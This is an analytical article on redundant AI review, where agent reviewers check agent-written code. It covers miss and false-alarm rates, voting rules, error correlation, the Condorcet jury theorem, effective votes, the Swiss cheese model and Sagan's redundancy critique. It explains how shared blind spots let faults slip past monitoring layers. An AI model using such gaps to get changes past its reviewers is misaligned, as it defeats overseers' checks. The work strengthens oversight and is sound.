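# Correlated errors and algorithmic monoculture in redundant AI review

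## What a second reviewer is supposed to add

Redundant review means having several reviewers check the same work in the hope that one will catch a fault another misses. Scientific journals and software companies have long done this with people. Since 2025, a growing number of organisations have done it with AI agents, and much of the work those agents check is also produced by AI agents.

Suppose a coding agent changes the payment code of an online shop and introduces a fault that charges the card twice if the connection drops and the customer's browser repeats the request. Before the change goes live, two reviewer agents read it, and each either flags a fault or lets the change through. Each of the three agents runs on a base model, which is the trained language model before anyone adds the prompts, tools and instructions that make it an agent. The two reviewers and the rule that combines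 their verdicts into one decision form a review stack. A fault that gets past the whole stack, as the double charge might, is called an escape.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, the company's coding agent. The engineers instruct Codex to review its own change, ask other agents for reviews, respond to their comments and repeat until no agent reviewer objects. Human review is optional. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, state that Codex's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

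The practice is more common in some settings than in others. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and found 2.83 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) up to April 2026 that carried an AI agent's signature. At least one AI agent had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 208,145 cases the reviewer was the same product as the author. Only 4,773 had reviews from both the author's own product and a different one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular repositories, agents were the only reviewers on 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review, in which 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders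 said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it goes in, so AI review is an extra layer at most of these firms.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a fault that is present or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound change. The miss rate is the share of faults that the reviewer fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags. A low miss rate alone doesn't make a reviewer useful, because a reviewer that flags everything never misses a fault.

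Whoever sets up a reviewer can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer guidelines ranging from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible, and the stricter settings produced fewer false alarms but more misses. They accepted more misses in the deployed product because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For training code-writing models, they prefer the opposite trade-off, since nobody has to read the false alarms.

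Misses are easier to count than false alarms. An investigator can plant a fault (a seeded fault) and check whether the reviewer finds it, but has to judge whether a flag on supposedly clean work is spurious. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, used panels of three language models for both decisions. The panel members' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on whether a review had found a seeded fault, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a flag on a clean copy was a real problem. Published false-alarm rates should therefore have wider error bars than published miss rates on seeded faults.

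### Three ways to combine verdicts

Using several reviewers requires a rule for when they disagree. Three rules are common: a change is blocked if any reviewer flags it, if a majority flag it, or only if all of them do. Medicine has used the same rules for decades to combine diagnostic tests. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the error rates of the any-positive and all-positive rules, assuming the tests err independently. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound changes. Multiplication then gives the following results.

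| Rule | Faults that escape | Sound changes that the stack blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must flag | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must flag | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Under the any-can-block rule, a fault escapes only if all three reviewers miss it (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but a single false alarm blocks a sound change. If all three must flag a change to block it, false alarms block fewer sound changes, but a fault escapes if any reviewer misses it. Majority voting lowers both error rates, which explains much of its appeal; the theory behind it goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. It needs at least three voters, though, and the running case has two reviewers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) points out that a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between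 two.

Real panels move in the directions the table predicts. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open models judge 492 database queries written by those same models. A panel accepted a query only if every judge approved it. They call this unanimity, but it is the any-can-block rule, since a single rejection blocks a query. Some judges working alone passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four and five passed few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, since "every extra judge is another chance to veto". Results for panels of the same size varied a good deal depending on which models were on them.

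Majority voting has some support too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a study of content moderation, a vote among three language models caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than single models did. The paper's explanation is that the vote overrules errors that only one model makes. But a fault that all the reviewers miss escapes under any of the three rules.

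Commercial products often mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes several agents that read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, followed by a verification step that filters out false positives. This step reduces false alarms, but it can also discard true findings. If only one agent looks for payment errors, the double charge has only one reviewer, however many agents read the change. The product neither approves nor blocks a change, so the customer sets the final rule.

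### Separate agents and independent errors

Every figure in the table depends on statistical independence, meaning that one reviewer's error doesn't change the probability of another's. If reviewer A misses the double charge, reviewer B must still have its usual 10% chance of missing it. This condition must hold separately for faulty work and for sound work. Two good reviewers will agree most of the time because both are right, and that agreement is harmless. Agreement is a problem when both are wrong on the same items.

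Two reviewers can be organisationally separate without making independent errors. The two agents in the running case may have different names ("security reviewer" and "correctness reviewer"), different prompts and separate conversations, and may never see each other's output, yet both can still fail to think of a repeated request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) draws this distinction between nominal and statistical independence. It adapts to AI agents the three kinds of independence that an IEEE engineering standard sets out for people who verify critical software. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts, and perhaps not its model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own process does not start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence, the paper's counterpart to financial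 independence, means that the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success. An organisation can audit all three from its records, but it has to measure whether the reviewers' errors are independent.

A second agent working separately can still add something, even on the same model. Sion and April seeded 46 faults in three small software services and compared the tests a coding agent had written for its own program with tests by a second agent, which used the same base model but started from a fresh context. The first agent's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second agent's detected 95.4%. The second agent did better on 11 faults, the first did better on one, and they tied on 34. A verifier on another provider's model also detected 85.1%. The study compared only one pair of models, and the other provider's model may have been the weaker tester, so this result doesn't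 show that a different model adds nothing. The study also measured how many faults each set of tests found, not how often two reviewers missed the same faults.

### The arithmetic for two reviewers

That coincidence has a standard measure, the error correlation ρ. It is 0 if two reviewers' errors are independent and 1 if the errors coincide fully. Let each of the two reviewers miss a share p of all faults. Under independence both miss a given fault with probability p × p. Dependence adds the covariance of their misses. The same sum appears in veterinary testing, where *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses it to work out how many infected sheep a pair of tests will overlook. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For an event that either happens or does not, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so with equal miss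 rates the product is p(1−p) and the covariance is ρp(1−p). Hence:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p)

Take p = 0.10, with a rule under which either reviewer can block.

| Error correlation ρ | Faults that escape both | B's miss rate on the faults that A missed | Faults that B adds, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

Out of 1,000 faults, reviewer A misses 100. If reviewer B's errors are independent of A's, B catches 90 of those 100. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, B catches 45. B finds 900 of the 1,000 faults in both cases, so no test of B alone could reveal the difference. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general point for medical tests, that positive dependence makes the second test less sensitive among the cases the first test called negative.

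B's contribution is proportional to 1 − ρ, so in the middle row, where ρ is 0.5, B keeps half its value and may still justify its cost. But an organisation that planned for a 1% escape rate gets five and a half times as many escapes. For anyone who sets a safety target, those extra escapes matter more than the value B retains.

Correlation can also be negative, which means that one reviewer tends to catch the faults the other misses. If both have a miss rate of 10%, fewer than 1% of faults then escape both reviewers, and ρ cannot fall below about −0.11, the point at which the two never miss the same fault. If the miss rates differ, the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations replaces the factor p(1−p), and ρ cannot reach 1 because the worse reviewer must miss some faults that the better one catches.

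Correlation between reviewers has the opposite effect on false alarms, which it reduces. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that when a positive result on any test counts as positive overall, positive correlation among healthy patients improves the combined specificity, the share of healthy people whom the tests clear. Similarly, two reviewers who each flag 5% of sound changes will together flag 9.75% if they err independently, 7.4% at ρ = 0.5, and 5% if their false alarms coincide. A team that adds a near-copy of its first reviewer will therefore see very few extra false alarms, and may mistake this for a sign of quality even though the new reviewer also adds very few catches. A low correlation on faulty work does not guarantee a low correlation on sound work, or vice versa.

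### What two reviewers can have in common

Errors coincide for reasons, and most of the candidates are visible before anyone runs a test.

- Weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Two agents on one base model have all of them in common.
- Training data. Models from different companies may have learned from the same public code, habitual mistakes included.
- The prompt. If both reviewers work from one checklist and the checklist omits repeated requests, neither has an instruction to look for them.
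- Evidence. Reviewers who see only the changed lines cannot find a fault that depends on a file elsewhere. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.
- The specification. If the document is silent about a dropped connection, both reviewers measure the code against the same silence. The author worked from that document too, so code, tests and reviews can all agree with one another and be wrong.
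- Tools. In Sion and April's study a defect in the software that ran the tests made valid tests fail on every program, correct ones included. It accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that they had first counted as invalid, and it hit verifiers from both providers.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that share components.

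Public records rarely show which of these things two agents share. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify products but not the models underneath, and two products may run on the same model. They also had no list of the true faults in the code, so they could not tell whether the errors of AI authors and AI reviewers are correlated.

OpenAI knows both the model that wrote the code and many of the faults, but its figures are still hard to interpret. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight is holding up. In a separate test on known faults, however, the reviewer consistently found a higher share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex's. That gap could come from a blind spot shared by Codex and the reviewer, or from a difference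 in the kinds of fault that people and Codex leave behind. The test can't show which, because it includes only problems that an earlier review model flagged and people then confirmed, and so leaves out any fault that model missed.

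## The Condorcet jury theorem and what correlation does to a vote

In the three-reviewer table, only majority voting lowered both misses and false alarms. The mathematical case for it dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about the chance that the majority of a jury is right. The modern version assumes that voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p (the voter's competence), p is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

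In AI review, the voters are reviewer agents, and an item is one piece of work, such as a code change. The two options are to flag the item or let it through. A reviewer is right when it flags faulty work or passes sound work.

### Why independent voters do better together

When two voters join a first, and all three are independently right on 70% of items, the new voters change the verdict only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong verdict on 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7% of items and overturn a right one on 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.3%. Majority voting therefore raises accuracy by 8.4 points, to 78.4%.

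Each further pair works the same way, and matters only when a single vote separates the two sides. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, writes the gain as a recurrence that he takes from a 1989 paper by Philip Boland. With Mₙ for the majority accuracy of n voters, q = 1 − p, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a:

Mₙ − Mₙ₋₂ = (p − q) × C(n−2, (n−1)/2) × (pq)^((n−1)/2)

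The gain is positive whenever p exceeds q, and it shrinks as n grows. Five voters at 70% reach 83.7%, seven reach 87.4% and nine reach 90.1%. Accuracy approaches 100% because of the law of large numbers. In a large group, the share of right votes settles close to p, which is more than half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) adds that, if both options are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining such votes produces fewer errors.

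The theorem's assumption of competence matters as much as its assumption of independence. If each of nine independent voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 26.7% of the time. A reviewer also needs to be right more than half the time on faulty work and on sound work separately. If one change in ten is faulty, a reviewer that passes everything is right on 90% of changes, but a majority vote of nine such reviewers catches none of the faults.

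Boland, and Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorem*, showed that the long-run result holds for independent voters of unequal ability if they are competent on average. But when ability varies, adding voters can make the majority less accurate. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the team would do better to rely on the first reviewer alone.

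*Thirteen theorems in search of the truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists further assumptions, including that the two options are equally likely at the outset. Another, tacit assumption is that voters report what they actually believe. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) challenged it in a paper on strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote decides the case only if the other eight split four to four. In that event, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which may be reason enough for her to vote against her own judgement. Work on strategic voting generally still assumes that voters' private information is independent, so it doesn't show what happens when reviewers share a blind spot.

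### When some items are hard for everyone

Voters can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same published figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too.

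The same thing can happen with numbers closer to those of a review stack. Suppose that each reviewer is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of items and 0.10 on the hard 20%, which might be faults like the double charge. Suppose also that reviewers err independently within each group. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70%.

Two of these reviewers are both right on 0.8 × 0.85² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 58% of items, whereas independence would give 49%. The difference, 0.09, is the covariance. Dividing it by p(1−p) = 0.21 gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.43. (It makes no difference whether one correlates errors or right answers, since each is the complement of the other.)

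Nine such reviewers reach a majority accuracy of 79.6% instead of 90.1%. The majority is right 99.4% of the time on the easy items, but less than once in a thousand on the hard items, because most reviewers get those wrong. Adding reviewers pushes accuracy towards 100% on the easy items and towards zero on the hard ones, so no panel of any size exceeds 80% overall.

Dietrich and Spiekermann turn this pattern into a theorem. They replace Condorcet's independence assumption with independence conditional on the problem, which includes the correct answer and everything that influences more than one voter, such as shared evidence, background theories, and even weather that gives people headaches. For a fixed problem, one voter's error gives no further information about another's. A voter's probability of being right must then vary with the problem. As the group grows very large, majority accuracy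 approaches the share of problems on which a voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which a voter has exactly a 50% chance of being right. In their example, 80% of problems are easy and 20% are hard, so majority accuracy approaches 80%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove that larger groups do better than smaller ones, but only if each competence level above 0.5 is at least as common as the level equally far below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4. When this condition fails, extra voters can make the group less accurate. Suppose advisers are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. One adviser is right 74% of the time. A majority vote of nine advisers is right 73.8% of the time, a vote of 101 is right about 71% of the time, and accuracy approaches 50% as the group grows. Accuracy falls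 slowly because 0.49 is so close to 0.5, and a team that compared panels of three, five and seven would hardly notice the decline.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The panel with 20% hard items violates it, because some items have competence 0.10 and none have 0.90, yet its accuracy rises with each added pair of reviewers up to the 80% ceiling.

Applying these theorems involves what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tension between independence and competence. Holding more shared influences fixed makes it more believable that the remaining errors are independent. But it also divides the items into narrower classes, including some on which every voter is usually wrong. The classical result needs both premises to hold for the same description of the problem, and they rarely do in real decisions.

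The limit formula implies that a team building a review stack can raise the ceiling only by moving items from the hard group to the easy one, for instance by giving reviewers evidence that they lacked. If half of the hard items became easy, the ceiling would rise to 90%. If reviewers instead improved from 0.85 to 0.99 on easy items and stayed at 0.10 on hard ones, a single reviewer would be right on 81.2% of items, but the correlation would rise to 0.83 and a vote of nine reviewers would be right on only 80.0%.

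### The effective number of votes

Correlation within a panel is easier to understand as a reduction in the number of voters. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, a vote that is correct with probability p has variance p(1−p). The average of n independent votes has variance p(1−p)/n, so a larger panel gives a steadier result.

With correlation, every pair of voters adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances (each pair counts twice), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

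Var(average) = p(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent voters whose average would vary by the same amount. Setting p(1−p)/n_eff equal to the expression above gives:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation ρ | n_eff of 3 voters | n_eff of 9 voters | n_eff of 100 voters | Ceiling 1/ρ |
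| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.43 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.43, nine reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones by this measure, and adding another 91 contributes less than a third of an independent vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a measurement of a real panel of nine AI judges that also came to two independent votes. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the number of independent votes in a panel of nine by almost half.

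The same variance appears in the best-known theorem about correlated votes, which Krishna Ladha published in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate it as a lower bound on majority accuracy. Let d be the expected number of right votes minus n/2, and σ² the variance of the number of right votes. The majority is then right with probability at least d²/(σ² + d²). For voters with equal competence and equal correlations this becomes:

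P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1−p)/n_eff]

Ladha's theorem gives a lower bound on majority accuracy that depends on n_eff and p. For small panels, the bound is well below actual accuracy. It is 63% for nine independent voters at 70%, who actually reach 90.1%, and 28% for the panel with hard items, which actually reaches 79.6%. The theorem is more useful for large panels. If the average correlation falls towards zero as the panel grows, n_eff grows without limit and majority accuracy still approaches 100%. Condorcet's conclusion therefore holds under some dependence, though the theorem allows less correlation as the panel grows. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, later extended the analysis to a general setting that includes both Ladha's correlated voters and voters of unequal competence.

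### The same correlation with different results

The formula for n_eff equates only variances, and majority accuracy depends on more than variance. A panel with an n_eff of 2 can therefore differ in accuracy from two independent voters.

In a second panel of nine, all the reviewers err on the same 15.52% of items, and on the rest each errs independently with probability 17.14%. As in the first panel, average accuracy is 70% and ρ is 0.43, so n_eff is 2.0. Yet the majority is right on 83.6% of items, four points more than in the first panel. The second panel does about as well as five independent voters would, while the first does only slightly better than three.

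A third panel comes from a model that Boland, Frank Proschan and Yung Liang Tong proposed in 1989. A non-voting opinion leader is right with probability p. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on a private judgement, which is also right with probability p. The leader need not be a person. Kaniovski mentions the quality of the evidence in court as a similar influence, and in a review stack it could be a summary of the change that every reviewer reads. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation between two voters in this model is ρ = π². The correlation arises only when both voters copy the leader, so two voters who each do so 30% of the time have a correlation of only 0.09.

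To reach ρ = 0.43, each voter must copy the leader about 65% of the time. Each voter is then right 90% of the time when the leader is right and 24% of the time when the leader is wrong. A panel of three is right 72.3% of the time and a panel of nine 71.2%, so adding six voters makes the panel slightly less accurate. A very large panel is as accurate as the leader, at 70%.

| Nine voters, each right on 70% of items | ρ | Majority right | Majority right in a very large panel | All nine wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
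| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0 | 90.1% | 100% | 0.002% | 99.95% |
| 20% of items hard for all | 0.43 | 79.6% | 80% | 7.7% | 70.5% |
| 15.5% of items fool everyone | 0.43 | 83.6% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 50.1% |
| Opinion leader | 0.43 | 71.2% | 70% | 2.5% | 91.3% |

The three correlated panels have the same accuracy per voter, the same ρ and the same n_eff, but their ranking depends on the voting rule. The panel in which some items fool everyone is the best of the three under majority voting and the worst under a rule that lets any one reviewer block a change. If every item in the table were a fault, 15.5% would escape all nine reviewers in that panel, compared with 2.5% in the panel with the opinion leader. An organisation that knows only the pairwise correlation can't tell which kind of panel it has.

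The last column matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of confidence. When voters are independent, a larger majority is more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives the probability that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where d now stands for the margin in votes. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. This relation can reverse when some items fool the whole panel. In the third row of the table, a unanimous verdict is right about half the time, while a split verdict is right 98.8% of the time, because even one dissenting vote shows that the item did not fool everyone. Real panels are unlikely to be so clear-cut, but unanimity among reviewers on the same base model still deserves much less trust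 than the formula for independent voters implies.

Even with three voters, accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how often the majority is right. The probability that at least two are right equals three times the probability that a given pair is right, minus twice the probability that all three are. Accuracy and pairwise correlation determine the first term but not the second. Kaniovski computes the resulting range of majority accuracy. For three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with pairwise correlations of 0.2, it runs from 70% to 90%. The majority can therefore do worse than a single voter or better than a majority of three independent voters, which is right 84.4% of the time. Even when all the pairwise correlations are zero, the range is 81.3% to 93.8%, because voters can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another as a group of three. *Majority Correctness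 in Social Networks* (2026), a study of voters who influence each other, makes the same point about larger electorates.

How competence varies from item to item determines a panel's accuracy. Software reliability researchers describe this variation with a difficulty function, which gives, for each item, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer errs on it. Estimating this function takes repeated verdicts on the same items, which is more data than it takes to build a table of pairwise correlations.

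### When correlation does little harm, or helps

If competence varies but stays above one half on every kind of item, correlation slows the improvement from adding voters but doesn't cap it. Suppose that voters are right with probability 0.8 on half the items and 0.6 on the other half. Average accuracy is again 70%, and ρ is about 0.05. Nine voters reach 85.7%, compared with 90.1% if they were independent. Accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though n_eff can't exceed 21, so a limit on the effective number of votes doesn't imply that accuracy is limited to less than 100%.

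The opinion-leader model has a threshold of this sort. For a more general voting model, Karge derives how much influence a leader can have before the guarantee of eventual success fails. With two options and voters who are each right 70% of the time, the limit is π = 0.29, or ρ = 0.08. A large panel outvotes a mistaken leader only below this limit, where each voter is still more often right than wrong when the leader errs.

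The effect of correlation also depends on the voting rule. Positive correlation makes broad agreement more common, on both right and wrong answers, so it helps when a right decision requires broad agreement. In Kaniovski's example of three voters who are each right 75% of the time, all three are right 42% of the time if they vote independently, and between 45% and 55% of the time if the correlation is 0.2. A review stack that blocks a change only when every reviewer flags it will therefore catch more faults if its reviewers' misses coincide, though requiring unanimity is still a poor way to catch them. In one family of joint distributions that Kaniovski studies, correlation doesn't change how often a simple majority of equally competent voters is right.

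Correlation can make a majority vote more accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If nine independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 26.7% of the time, but if all nine always vote alike, the majority is right 40% of the time. A majority vote among near-copies therefore catches more of the faults that reviewers usually miss than a majority vote among independent reviewers. A rule that lets any one reviewer block approval avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

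Negative correlation is better than independence under Ladha's bound, because it makes n_eff larger than n. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case, in which exactly a bare majority of the voters is right on every item and chance decides which ones. With nine voters, each is right only 55.6% of the time, and the panel is never wrong. (They write that Ladha's bound falls to zero here as the panel grows. In fact the number of right votes doesn't vary, so σ² is zero and the bound equals 100%.)

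Votes on a panel can be negatively correlated only to a limited extent. Nine voters can't have an average correlation below −1/8, and as Kaniovski remarks, three voters can't each vote the opposite way from the other two. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha's more realistic suggestion was negative dependence between groups of voters, which can raise majority accuracy even when some of the voters are poorly informed. In review, that would mean having reviewers with different blind spots.

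A team also should not try to lower correlation by withholding useful evidence from its reviewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation makes votes less independent by giving voters more sources in common, but usually also makes each voter more competent. Trębacz and colleagues' code reviewer did better when it could read the whole repository. If every reviewer in a stack had that access, their remaining errors might well be more correlated, but the stack could still let fewer faults through.

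## The Swiss cheese model and the mathematics of shared failures

In the Swiss cheese model, well known in safety research, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The psychologist James Reason developed the model from his studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces its development over about ten years and credits the direct influence of John Wreathall, a colleague from industry. In AI review, each slice is a reviewer agent, and each hole is a fault that the reviewer misses. The model fits a review stack in which any reviewer can block a change, because a fault then escapes only if every reviewer misses it.

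### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, began with accidents in systems that had several safeguards. Engineers had protected many dangerous technologies against any single failure, so the accidents that still happened required several failures together, each necessary and none sufficient.

Reason divided these failures into active and latent. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots and control-room operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff whose harmful effects may not appear for years. He compared latent failures to pathogens in the body that cause disease only in combination with something else.

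Reason's figures came from the nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had traced 180 events to 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these and design deficiencies 33%. He estimated that operators initiated only about 8% of the root causes, and that most came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. Investigators assigned these causes after the event, so the percentages depend partly on how far back they chose to look.

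Reason's 1990 drawing showed five planes, one behind another, rather than slices of cheese. They stood for decision makers, line management, working conditions, productive activities and defences, and an accident needed a "trajectory of opportunity" through them. His book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* followed in 1997. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, describes the layers as slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. It uses the term "latent conditions" instead of "latent failures" and adds that the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure and fatigue, provoke errors. Others, such as untrustworthy alarms or unworkable procedures, are long-lasting holes in the defences.

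Either an active failure or a latent condition could let the double charge from the running case through. A reviewer agent that fails on one run to work out what happens after the connection drops, but would have caught the fault on another run, has made an active failure. A checklist that omits repeated requests is a latent condition, because it existed before anyone wrote the change and weakens every reviewer that works from it.

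Reason thought it was better to target latent conditions, because people can find them before an accident, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. He also distinguished types of failure from tokens, their individual instances. Poor training is a type, and correcting it could remove a whole class of errors. Similarly, adding a check for repeated requests to the checklist might help with many payment faults, whereas a patch for one double charge fixes only that fault.

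### Why the holes line up

The Swiss cheese drawing shows separate slices, with nothing to explain why their holes would align. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they happen to align. If that were right, the layers would fail independently, and three slices, each with holes covering a tenth of its area, would let through one hazard in a thousand.

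Reason didn't think errors were random in this way. In the 2000 article he wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He attributed the alignment of holes to latent conditions, since one decision high in an organisation can open holes in several layers. But his picture doesn't show this, and he gave no method for calculating how often the holes should line up.

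Another common complaint is that the model is too linear. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) classes it as a chain-of-event model, alongside a 1930s model in which an accident is a row of falling dominoes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) calls it "complex linear". *Understanding the 'Swiss Cheese Model' and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports that some authors have dismissed the model as an oversimplification and others have modified it to suit health care. It replies that people often misunderstand the underlying theory, which it describes as one of failed or missing barriers at four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. The 1990 paper gives this reply some support, because it describes a network of causes rather than a chain,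 in which one management failure can produce many kinds of hazardous condition and one condition can come from many management failures.

Reason made some of the sharpest criticisms himself. In 1990 he called the pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and its terms unacceptably vague. He compared it to the theory of accident proneness, which failed once researchers found that the people who had the most accidents kept changing. He wrote that his own metaphor would fail too if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. The same standard applies to a review stack. After a fault gets past every reviewer, anyone can name a hole in each one, but that does not predict the next fault.

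Reason also warned that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it. If one reviewer catches what another missed, no customer is harmed, and the team won't learn of the miss unless it records each reviewer's verdict separately. Otherwise, a reviewer can get steadily worse unnoticed while a better one catches its mistakes.

### When an extra checker adds risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can cause failures. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen.

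Adding a component may also add a new way for everything to fail at once. Sagan illustrates this with jet engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep the aircraft flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing (far too high for a real engine, but convenient for arithmetic), the aircraft is lost 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Two engines are best, and Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis to settle on two for its 777. Similarly, an added guard may turn out to work for the attackers.

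Checkers may also rely on each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike a mechanical backup, a guard knows that other guards are on duty. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), a reply to Sagan, Carroll describes two pilots who were supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. Each assumed that the other had done it. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had helped review it. The essay suggests that having so many reviewers may have made each one less thorough. That may be so, but the reviewers would also have missed the error if they had all worked hard from drawings that concealed it.

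Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Each joint in Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals. On the night before the launch, managers who had wanted to postpone it changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal. Sagan offers overcompensation as an alternative to explanations that stress pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of abnormal results. Whichever explanation of the managers' decision is right, the seals failed from a common cause, because the cold weakened both.

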